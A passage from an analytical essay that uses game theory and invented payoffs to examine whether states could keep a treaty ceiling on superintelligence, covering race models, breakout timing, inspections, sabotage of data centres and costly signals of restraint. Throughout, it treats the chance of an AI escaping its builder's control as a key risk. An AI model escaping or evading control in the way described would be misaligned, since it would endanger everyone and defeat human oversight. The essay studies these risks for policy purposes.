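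Their argument is weaker against a ceiling than against a ban on military AI. To enforce a ban, inspectors have to find out what a model is for, whereas under a ceiling that applies to everyone, they only need to know whether a model, or the work that produced it, exceeds the limit. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), limits on AI in nuclear weapons would be very difficult to verify even with highly intrusive inspections, but those limits, like a ban on military AI, restrict what AI is used for.

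Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the period between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. The ban would have been much easier to check, because nobody would have had to tell a lorry from an army transport, but far too costly for the economy. A ceiling involves a milder version of the same trade-off. Applying it to hospitals and companies as well as armies makes cheating easier to detect, but is also why the civilian cost could be so high.

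This removes only part of the problem. A data centre that trains commercial models may also handle computing for an intelligence agency, so an inspector who came to measure a training run could learn about that work too. How far technical methods could prevent this depends on the terms of the agreement.

### A test for limits on military AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) propose a broader test, based on whether states want a limit (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility).

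Desirability depends on a weapon's military value and on its "horribleness", which includes the suffering it causes and the risk that it will upset the political order or start a war. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor. States have mostly given up the use of chemical weapons but not of nuclear weapons, which are more horrible but also more useful. Chemical weapons still have some military value because they force enemy soldiers to fight in masks. Most states refrain from using them because they find them abhorrent or fear a reply in kind. In the Second World War, Germany used gas to murder people who could not retaliate, but did not use it against powers that could.

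An agreement is more feasible if it draws a clear line, if the parties can comply and check on each other, and if it needs only a few members. Its legal form matters much less.

Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is unlikely to work, but that states might limit particular uses. They were not writing about superintelligence, but the test gives a mixed result for a ceiling. The small number of states involved helps, because the United States and China lead and relatively few companies can make the most advanced chips. Military value counts against a ceiling if leaders think superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. The chance of losing control gives states a reason to agree to a ceiling, as a weapon's horribleness gives them a reason to ban it.

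A clear line is harder to draw for AI than it was for gas. Everyone understood "no gas", but people disagree about what counts as AI, let alone superintelligence. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on new weapons last better if they are based on the weapon's purpose rather than on technical details that may soon change. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is such a detail. The Sanders and Casar bill refers to abilities instead, but inspectors would find those harder to measure than computation. A ceiling may therefore need both a definition based on abilities and a simple limit on computation that the parties revise regularly.

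### How superintelligence differs

In 1946 one side would have had to give up a working weapon while the other gave up only its research. If states agreed to a ceiling before anyone had built superintelligence, none of them would have to give up a working system, and no officers' careers or war plans would depend on one. But the state closest to the limit would still have an advantage in any breakout, so a ceiling would not remove the dispute over who gives up more.

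The military value of superintelligence is also much less certain than that of a battleship or an atomic bomb. Missile defence is the closest comparison. This uncertainty can make a government more willing to accept a ceiling, since it may not want to pay for a race that might win it nothing, but it can also make a government refuse to give up something that might prove decisive. If a scientific advance made superintelligence look both controllable and militarily decisive after the agreement was in force, the temptation to leave would increase, even if neither country's intentions had changed.

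The builder's possible loss of control is the largest difference. Germs are the nearest precedent, because they could infect the attacker's own troops.

The danger of losing control could make a ceiling easier to enforce. In the earlier example, a decisive weapon was worth 900 to a successful cheater, and inspections needed a 90% chance of catching it. Suppose the cheater also had a 25% chance of losing control, at a cost of 2,000. Its expected gain from cheating successfully would fall to

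0.75 × 900 − 0.25 × 2,000 = 175,

and a 64% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. That is below the 75% that the state could safely accept, so an agreement that was impossible before would become possible.

The result depends on what the cheater's leaders believe about the danger. If they trusted their own scientists to keep control, they would still expect a gain of 900, whatever the real risk. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme for more than a decade after the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

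## Working out how military value changes the incentive to agree

Two governments can both be better off under a ceiling and still fail to keep it. If each would do better by building superintelligence whatever the other did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and end up in a race that neither wanted. If each would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, they are in a coordination game, which some writers call a stag hunt or trust dilemma. A ceiling can then last, but so can a race, because neither government wants to be the only one that stops.

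The security value of superintelligence helps determine which game the states are in, and an analyst can use three published models to calculate its effect. The calculations below use the invented payoffs from the earlier race example. The winner gets 100 in civilian value and gains 200 in security, for a total of 300. The loser gets 60 in civilian value but loses 200 in security, for a total of −140.

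### Agreeing to slow down

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two countries racing to AGI. The same reasoning can apply to superintelligence. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks, without knowing what the other will choose. The model has four quantities:

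- A is what the country that gets there first receives.
- B is what the other country receives.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace gets there first if its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, for example because an AI escapes control or a crisis turns into a war.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

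| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps to the baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. It also brings the cost c on both countries. Accelerating therefore pays if

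(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will bear c anyway, so a country always does better by accelerating too. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the inequality holds, and in a coordination game when c exceeds the other side.

Let x be 0.4 and c be 20. On civilian value alone, the gap between winner and loser is 40. Since 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is well below 20, the countries are in a coordination game. Security value adds 400 to the gap, bringing it to 440. Since 0.1 × 440 = 44, which is more than 20, the countries are now in a prisoner's dilemma.

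| What the two countries do | Payoff on civilian value only | Payoff with security value |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 80 | 80 |
| This country accelerates alone | 64 | 104 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 60 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 56 | 16 |

Security value doesn't change what the countries get if they behave alike. If they race, each loses 20 points in either column. But security value makes accelerating alone much more attractive and holding back alone much worse.

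Only the gap between A and B affects the choice, so shared gains make no difference. If AGI made both countries 1,000 points richer whoever built it, neither would have more or less reason to accelerate. The choice does depend on how much a government values security. If it would trade w civilian points for a point of security, the gap is 40 + 400w, and the dilemma begins when the gap exceeds 200, which happens when w is above 0.4.

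Abraham and colleagues also study a longer game, in which the countries choose a pace again and again until one of them builds AGI. Suppose both promise to keep to the baseline, and each will accelerate for good once it sees the other accelerate. If ordinary AI earns them the same income at either pace, the condition for keeping the promise simplifies to

chance that AGI arrives in one round × (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

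With security value included, that chance has to be below 20/44, or about 45%. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. The two countries could therefore keep their promise while AGI was years away but find that harder as AGI came within reach, unless they also got faster at detecting cheating. Repetition does not always help. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that the competition gets worse if the game is repeated or if "wonder weapons" that come with AGI are added.

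### How bad a loss of control has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model superintelligence directly in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses makes its system as safe as possible. Racing is faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The safety level s is therefore 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race.

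A safe win is worth 1. The loser then gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Both states lose C if control is lost. The last two quantities are the front-runner's lead and σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A high σ makes the result of the race depend less on who is ahead or faster.

Depending on these values, the states are in one of four "worlds":

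- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race. This is the coordination game.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause, and racing is not a stable outcome.
- In Subversion, the front-runner pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

A state whose rival is pausing will pause too if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning if both behave alike) − 1.

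If the states are level, the rival's chance is 0.5. With σ at 0.1 and W at 1, the right-hand side is

1/0.15 × (1 − e^(−1.5)) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.59.

A mutual pause is therefore stable only if losing control is at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. If W falls to 0.7, this threshold falls to 0.81. In both cases, racing alone would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%, but the state has less to gain from winning when W is lower.

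A state needs a stronger reason to pause when its rival is racing than when its rival also pauses. By a similar formula, C must be at least 8.86 for a state to pause while its rival races if W is 1, and at least 5.91 if W is 0.7. Two evenly matched states are in Preemption when C is below the threshold for pausing if the rival also pauses, in Trust when C is between that threshold and the higher one for pausing while the rival races, and in Safe Harmony when C is above the higher one.

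To apply this model to the invented payoffs, suppose that losing control means a loss of 900 points for each state. On civilian value alone, winning is worth 100, so C is 9. Including security raises the value of winning to 300, so C falls to 3. W rises from 0.4 to 440/300, or about 1.47. Roussel and colleagues do not let W go above 1, but their algebra still works if it does.

| | W | C | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races | World |
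|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian value only | 0.4 | 9 | 0.04 | 2.95 | Safe Harmony |
| With security value | 1.47 | 3 | 2.80 | 13.5 | Trust |

Without security value, the two states would pause even if they distrusted each other. With it, they pause only if they trust each other, and if the catastrophe were slightly smaller, they would be in Preemption.

A large lead creates a different problem. Suppose W is 1 and the front-runner would have an 88% chance of winning if both states behaved alike. If C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the front-runner does best to pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather do so safely. The laggard has little chance of winning if it pauses, so it races. An adviser to a leading state therefore can't assume that the rival will pause too.

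Uncertainty makes a pause easier. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the first threshold for level states from 1.59 to 0.76, because racing alone then raises a state's chance of winning only to about 68%. A discovery that made the route to superintelligence clearer could therefore end a stable pause.

### A ceiling that nobody crosses

In both models, one state still wins even if both show restraint. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will build AGI, however carefully the two proceed. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause ends with one state building a safe superintelligence. The models are therefore a better guide to an agreement to slow down than to a lasting ceiling, under which neither state would build superintelligence or get its benefits.

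In the RAND example, mutual restraint was worth 80 points to each country because each still had an even chance of winning. Under a lasting ceiling, it is worth 0, the value of life with permitted AI. If a state that broke the ceiling alone were sure to win, it would get 100 points in civilian value minus a shared loss of 20, or 80 points. A shared loss of 20 was enough to support a slower race. To deter a state from breaking a lasting ceiling, the loss would have to exceed 100 points, or 300 once security value is included.

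*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post of August 2026 by a philosophy teacher on LessWrong, has a simpler model that fits a ceiling better. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side builds it, that side loses control with probability q, and both sides get the catastrophe payoff D. Otherwise the builder gets W, which here means the whole value of winning. A state that expects its rival to comply will comply too if building is worth less than 0:

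(1 − q)W − q|D| < 0.

Rearranging gives

q > W / (W + |D|).

If D is −900 and only civilian value counts, the threshold chance of losing control is 100/(100 + 900) = 10%. Adding security value raises it to 300/(300 + 900) = 25%. If leaders put the chance of losing control between 10% and 25%, security value turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The loser's payoff does not appear in the threshold because a state that expects its rival to comply has no defeat to fear. Only the prospect of winning can tempt it to break the ceiling. Fear of defeat matters when the state doubts that its rival will comply.

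Neither state would want the ceiling if the risk were low enough. In a race between equals, each expects 80 points if the winner keeps control, so the race is worth (1 − q) × 80 − q × 900 to each. This is positive if q is below about 8%. Security value does not change that figure, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

| Chance of losing control | Civilian value only | With security value |
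|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | Both prefer a race to a ceiling | Both prefer a race to a ceiling |
| 8% to 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% to 25% | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 25% | Coordination game | Coordination game |

Between equal states, security value does not affect whether a ceiling would make both better off. But it greatly widens the range of risks at which both would benefit from a ceiling and neither would comply with it.

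The post is partly a reply to a commentator, Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint could work only if the chance of catastrophe was "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that held back could not retaliate. The formula gives 50% only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, a 10% chance is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough.

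That reply is sound, but the ratio of nine is easier to reach when winning is worth less. If winning is worth 300, the loss from catastrophe would have to be 2,700 rather than 900. The post reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, and concludes that company leaders should consider an agreement with China feasible. But with the payoffs used here, a leader who put the risk at exactly 10% and counted security value would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

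The result also depends on how much the government cares about security. At a 30% risk, the dilemma returns if the government values a point of security at more than about 1.43 civilian points.

### How much trust a state needs

Even in a coordination game, a state will comply only if it is confident enough that its rival will comply too. The table gives one state's expected payoffs, assuming a 30% chance of losing control and, as in the post, an even chance of finishing first if both states build.

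| Who builds superintelligence | Payoff on civilian value only | Payoff with security value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| This state only | −200 | −60 |
| Both | −214 | −214 |
| The rival only | −228 | −368 |

Each figure combines the prize and the catastrophe, weighted by their probabilities. With security value included, for example, this state expects 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 900 = −60 points if it alone builds superintelligence.

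Let r be the probability that the rival complies. On civilian value alone, the state does better to comply if

(1 − r) × (−228) > r × (−200) + (1 − r) × (−214).

This simplifies to 200r > 14(1 − r), so r has to be above 14/214, or about 7%. With security value, the same steps give 60r > 154(1 − r), and r has to be above 154/214, or about 72%.

If only civilian value were at stake, a state would therefore still have reason to comply even if it thought its rival would probably cheat. With security value included, it needs to be fairly sure that its rival will comply. Being the only one to comply now leaves it 154 points worse off than joining the race, instead of 14, and cheating on a compliant rival loses it 60 points instead of 200. Most of the work of an agreement would go into giving each state that confidence.

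The confidence the state needs in its rival's compliance falls quickly as the risk of losing control rises. Just above the 25% threshold, it would need to be almost certain. At a 40% risk it needs to be 42% confident, and at 50% only 27%.

A leading state needs more assurance of compliance than its rival does. If one state would win 70% of races, it has to be about 78% confident that its rival will comply, while the rival has to be only about 61% confident. The leader loses more by complying alone because it gives up a race it would probably have won, so inspections that satisfied the trailing state might not satisfy the leader.

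These results assume that the winner of a race could dominate the loser. If superintelligence might not be able to disarm a nuclear power, the security prize is smaller. In the earlier discussion of disarming strikes, sole possession was worth about 22% of what it would be worth if a strike were certain to work on the middle estimate, and 43% on the high estimate. The table applies those percentages to the 200 points of security.

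| Security gained by the winner and lost by the loser | Risk at which the dilemma ends | Confidence needed at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7% |
| 44 (middle estimate) | 14% | 21% |
| 86 (high estimate) | 17% | 35% |
| 200 (domination certain) | 25% | 72% |

An analyst who doubts that a disarming strike would work should therefore expect a ceiling to be much easier to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with payoffs meant only to rank the outcomes. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They first reduce the mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, which leaves the dilemma in place. They then reduce racing alone to 3 because it might not bring a decisive advantage, so a state no longer gains anything by racing against a rival that holds back.

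### If the rival is certain to race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe cannot stop a race that is already under way. In such a race, each side expects the other to deploy a system soon, and a catastrophe would harm both sides whoever caused it. Each side therefore counts the same harm whether it deploys or waits, so that harm doesn't affect its choice.

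The same cancellation occurs in the table of payoffs at a 30% risk. If the rival is sure to build, the state expects −368 from holding back and −214 from building too. A 30% chance of losing 900 takes 270 points off both figures, so the 154-point difference comes entirely from the prize. If the loss were 9,000, the difference would still be 154. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy despite expecting to lose by it the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it makes deployment more harmful without making either side wait. Tan also expects that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, since the prize for winning would remain.

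Tan presents this as a reply to Abraham and colleagues, whose model lets both countries choose before the race begins. But that model gives the same answer once the rival has accelerated. The disagreement is over whether a government should treat its rival's race as inevitable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they do not think any real government is in that position. A state that races can also persuade its rival to race, so if they are right, an adviser who assumes that the rival is certain to race may help to cause it.

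The cancellation also depends on the risk staying the same when a second state joins. Suppose one project alone has a 30% chance of losing control, but the chance is higher when two race each other. If the chance with two is above about 46%, a mutual race is worth less than −368, and a state does better to stop even if its rival carries on. A large enough increase in risk would thus turn Tan's race into something like Safe Harmony. Nobody has measured how much competition adds to the risk, so an analyst should test several values.

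### Whether a decisive prize makes racing more dangerous

The calculations so far have increased the value of winning the race while holding the danger constant. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is a mistake, because the features that would make superintelligence militarily decisive would also make a race to build it more dangerous.

The first danger is war, because a rival that believes the winner will be able to cancel its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race them. The United States might hide the project, but that would be hard given the electricity, chips and people involved. Or its rivals might think they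 could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, since China has more reason to attack if it can't steal the results, and the United States loses its lead if China can.

The second danger is loss of control. A militarily decisive system would do more harm if it escaped, and it would probably also be harder to control, because a decisive lead requires a sudden jump in capabilities, which would leave little time to test methods of control.

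Even if a state avoided war and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it might gain the same advantage over their own country that the state had gained over others. Katzke and Futerman think this could end liberal democracy in the United States, which many supporters of a race want to protect. This third danger is a good reason for a legislature or a public to oppose a race, but a weaker one for a president who expects to be in charge of the system.

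Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. But these payoffs build in the assumption that racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint, which supporters of a race deny.

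A more useful test is to raise the risk of catastrophe along with the value of winning. Suppose the race for a decisive weapon raises that risk from 30% to 45%. A state would then need to be about 34% confident that its rival would comply, instead of 72%. Katzke and Futerman's argument can therefore offset much of the effect of security value. To offset all of it and bring the required confidence back to 7%, the risk would have to reach about 79%, unless catastrophe was also assigned a value below −900.

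Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that AI companies are plainly racing, but that this does not show that going fast serves even their selfish interests.

### Leaders who discount the danger

These arguments for restraint all rely on leaders taking catastrophe seriously, but Katzke and Futerman give an example of a leader who does and still races. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival will choose the 10% risk, even though losing control threatens all of humanity. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10% would reverse the choice.

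Many leaders may see much less danger than that, or expect any disaster to come after they have left office. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that leaders could also see superintelligence as a chance to escape ageing and death, although the author replies that few government decision-makers think about this yet. Even leaders who are afraid may not act cautiously. The economists Growiec and Prettner, whom Tan cites, argue that a greater risk to human survival makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing it.

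Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, because they think leaders increasingly recognise the danger of losing control. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter that called for a pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

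This evidence is about worry, whereas C in their model measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. If leaders now think superintelligence is both more dangerous and more useful in war, C may not have risen. In its essay on the same model, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the downsides.

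The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, and list this as a limitation. Suppose the first government puts the chance of losing control at 30% and the second puts it at 15%. With security value included, the second government is in a prisoner's dilemma and will build superintelligence whatever the first does. The first would accept a ceiling if it could be 72% confident that the second would comply, but it has good reason to doubt this if it knows what the second believes.

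## Choosing terms that lower the security cost

The terms of a ceiling partly determine how much a state risks by signing it. In the earlier example with a 30% risk of losing control, a state had to be about 72% confident that its rival would comply, because holding back alone could end in defeat. Better terms can lower the confidence required by making breakout harder to complete in secret or less damaging if it succeeds.

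### A timing check

A ceiling gives a state enough warning if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Detection time runs from the day the rival starts cheating until the state has enough evidence to act. Response time is how long the state then needs to stop the rival's project or catch up. Breakout time is how long the rival needs to build superintelligence once it starts cheating.

Nobody knows how long a breakout would take, but an analyst can estimate it roughly by dividing the amount of progress between the ceiling and superintelligence by the speed of a secret project. The progress is measured in years of research at the 2026 pace, and the speed is relative to that pace. Secrecy slows a project down by limiting its chips and people, but AI that can do research speeds it up. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI progress into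 a year. Scher and colleagues think AIs doing AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

The table uses invented distances and speeds, and assumes that detection takes six months and the response nine, or 15 months in all.

| Ceiling | Distance to superintelligence | Speed of a secret project | Breakout time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below superintelligence | 1 year | 5 times the 2026 pace | 2.4 months | −12.6 months |
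| About human level | 3 years | 2 times | 18 months | 3 months |
| Near the models of 2025 | 6 years | Half | 144 months | 129 months |

A lower ceiling helps because a cheater has further to go and weaker AI to help it get there. But both countries also give up more medicine, income and ordinary military AI. On these numbers, the lowest ceiling gives the states far more time than they need, while the highest gives them a year too little.

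The middle ceiling barely passes the timing check. If the secret project worked at 2.5 times the 2026 pace instead of 2 times, breakout would take 14.4 months and the response would come too late. The distance may also shrink over the years as chips improve and researchers discover better methods despite the ban. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their limits on training after the agreement takes effect, and the parties could repeat the timing check each time.

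Other countries have breakout times too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably reach their level in a couple of years. That country would still have to develop superintelligence, but the two signatories could not safely ignore it.

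### Finding a secret project

Large training runs are the easiest part of a breakout to detect. Suppose a state hid 10,000 H100 chips and used them for a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit. At full speed, the run would take about four months. The chips alone would cost roughly $300 million at 2025 prices and draw about 7 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes.

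Scher and colleagues would look for such a site through chip sales records, electricity use, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. At declared sites, inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. They would need continuing physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking. The draft's research ban, which relies on interviews and whistleblowers, seems much harder to enforce, because a few people with a better algorithm need not buy or build anything unusual.

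Inspectors can also be unlucky, so a fixed detection time of six months is a simplification. Suppose instead that they have a 10% chance of finding a secret project each month. With a breakout time of 18 months and a response time of nine, they have nine months to find it, and their chance of success is

1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 0.61.

That is too low to deter cheating in the earlier example, where the chance of being caught had to be at least 67%, or 90% for a decisive weapon. Raising the monthly chance to 20% would bring the total to 87%. Cutting the response time to three months instead would bring the total to 79%, without any extra intrusion.

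A state could respond faster to a rival's breakout by keeping a team of researchers and a stock of chips ready to restart its own project. But this reserve would also shorten the state's own breakout time, and the rival could reasonably take it for preparation to cheat. It would be safer to keep the chips at declared sites, doing permitted work for hospitals or companies. A state that wanted to use them for a breakout would then have to expel the inspectors, and its rival would know within a day.

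### Surviving a breakout

A secure second-strike force reduces what a state gains from successful cheating, though it does not make cheating harder. On the earlier middle estimate of the chance of a disarming strike, the confidence a state needed in its rival fell from 72% to 21%. Countries could support a ceiling by keeping more submarines at sea, using several kinds of nuclear force and disconnecting their command systems from outside networks, and they can take most of these steps without anyone's permission.

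These forces also give a state more time to respond. If Pimpale is right that preparing a disarming strike would take at least two years, a state that detected a breakout too late to stop it could use that time to protect its deterrent. The time would not help against a cyberattack that worked within days or a superintelligence that escaped its builder's control.

Permitted defensive AI, such as tools that repair software, reduces other losses from a breakout. But a model that can find and repair software flaws can usually exploit them too, and a powerful general model approved for defence might also speed up forbidden research. In the middle row of the table, if such a model raised a secret project's speed from 2 to 3, breakout time would fall from 18 months to 12, and the agreement would fail the timing check. So it would make sense to exempt narrow defensive systems first and keep more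 general ones at sites both sides can monitor.

### Penalties and Protective Actions

Penalties can partly make up for weak inspections. If the loss for a cheater caught in time rose from 100 points to 300, a decisive weapon worth 900 would require only a 75% chance of detection instead of 90%, because

0.75 × 300 = 0.25 × 900.

A penalty has to take effect before the breakout succeeds, since a state with a decisive advantage could ignore sanctions. Other countries must also be willing to impose it. Scher and colleagues include sanctions and visa bans, which would probably work well against a small country that depends on trade but would do much less to deter the United States or China.

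The draft treaty therefore also permits force, under the heading "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence or about to start, a party may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy the data centre. The target may be a country that never signed. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, measures such as sanctions must be tried first. The attacking state must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression or retaliate against it.

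That promise is the weakest part of the arrangement. A government whose data centres were hit by American missiles would be under enormous pressure to respond, whatever it had signed. It might also sincerely dispute the evidence, particularly if the attacker refused to reveal its intelligence sources. The clause is more useful for agreeing in advance what would provoke an attack and what limits the attack would have.

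### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar form of deterrence that does not need a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and each state holds back because it expects this. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in roughly this position because AI projects are easy to disrupt.

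The rivals would begin with spying and could move on to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, then bomb the data centre. Beyond that, they could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. To keep such a conflict limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps to one another, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections that show which projects are harmless. AI systems might carry out some inspections and report only whether a site complied, which would protect its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would work if no state would use force to uphold it.

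In the timing check, sabotage shortens the response time. If the response took one month instead of nine, the time to spare under the human-level ceiling would rise from three months to 11. The state would still need to detect the project and know where the important chips were.

Sabotage may also fail. The builder could spread the work over several sites, put some of them underground and hide copies of the model elsewhere. Destroying a data centre might then delay it only by the months it took to find new chips. If the researchers had already discovered a much more efficient training method, a small secret site might be enough to finish the work. The threat of sabotage is most convincing while superintelligence requires enormous data centres, and it could weaken just when a breakout became easy.

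The other objection is that sabotage may escalate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from the newsletter Geopolitics of AGI, opposes making limits on AI depend on threats of war between the major powers. It proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Some invented numbers show how much the risk of escalation matters. Suppose a rival's project has a 50% chance of leading to domination, at a cost of 200 points to the other state. Doing nothing then costs that state 100 points on average. Sabotage with a 60% chance of success would reduce the expected loss to 40. But if it also had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that cost 2,000 points, the state would expect to lose

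40 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 140.

The state would do better not to attack. Sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 3%, and if the builder thinks the chance is higher, it may doubt the threat. The state might still attack, because its leaders could misjudge the odds or mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for domination. Patell and Guest's survey of the debate places Hendrycks and colleagues at the extreme that considers preventive conflict most likely, so the scheme may suit a world where such conflict is more likely than it really is.

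### Convincing a rival that it is safe

Patell and Guest examine restraint, a different way to prevent such attacks. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if it had the power. Restraint does not limit AI, but it could support a ceiling by making each side less afraid of what would happen if the ceiling failed.

A government can show restraint through costly signals, meaning actions whose cost makes its promises easier to believe. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost:

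- With tied hands, a state pays only if it breaks its word, for example through damage to its reputation.
- Sunk costs fall on the state at once, whatever it does later. Scrapping missile launchers would be one example.
- Instalment costs continue over time, such as the expense of hosting inspectors every year.
- Reducible costs also start at once, but the state can recover part of them later. A data centre suited only to civilian work, for instance, might pay for itself if its owner stuck to that work.

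Superintelligence makes all these signals harder to believe. Suppose a government would lose 20 points of reputation by breaking a public promise. That loss might be enough to deter it from breaking a trade agreement, but not from breaking a promise to forgo domination worth 200 points. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI made a country vastly richer, even a fine that looks huge today might become trivial. They also describe a type shift problem, in which today's leaders are sincere but change their minds once they have overwhelming power, or lose office to people who never shared their intentions.

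A foreclosure guarantee would avoid much of this, because it makes the threatening action very difficult or impossible. For instance, the United States might give up equipment it would need to carry out a disarming strike. Patell and Guest also suggest more modest steps, such as adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the instructions that govern AI models, and changing who may authorise the models' military use. But a rival would have trouble checking that the military's own models followed the same instructions.

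Government promises may not be enough if foreigners see American companies as part of the state. Chinese military researchers apparently saw them this way after DeepMind's AlphaGo system beat the best human players at the board game Go. A ceiling avoids part of this problem because it binds companies as well as governments.

Patell and Guest think that restraint is very hard to demonstrate if everyone is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. It becomes easier when rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it first, or that it would last. A rival that needs only a little reassurance might accept imperfect signals. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the best chance of winning.

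### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller of RAND offer a strategy for a world without a ceiling, called AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons quickly, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of AI progress. A rival would have less reason to attack a country that could recover. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when changes in nuclear forces made the superpowers' rivalry more stable.

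Rideout's great practical advantage is that a country can start alone. It gives up no civilian value and needs no inspectors. But it doesn't change the chance of losing control unless calmer governments also choose to spend longer on safety. It could also fail if superintelligence produced new weapons faster than anyone could counter them.

The same preparations would make a ceiling safer to sign. In the example with a 30% risk of losing control, suppose resilience halved one state's security loss from defeat, from 200 to 100. The confidence it needed in its rival would fall only from 72% to about 66%, because winning would still be worth as much to it. If both states became equally resilient, so that the winner gained only 100, the confidence needed would fall to about 39%. Each state therefore has some reason to want its rival to be resilient too.

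### Terms that favour the leader or the follower

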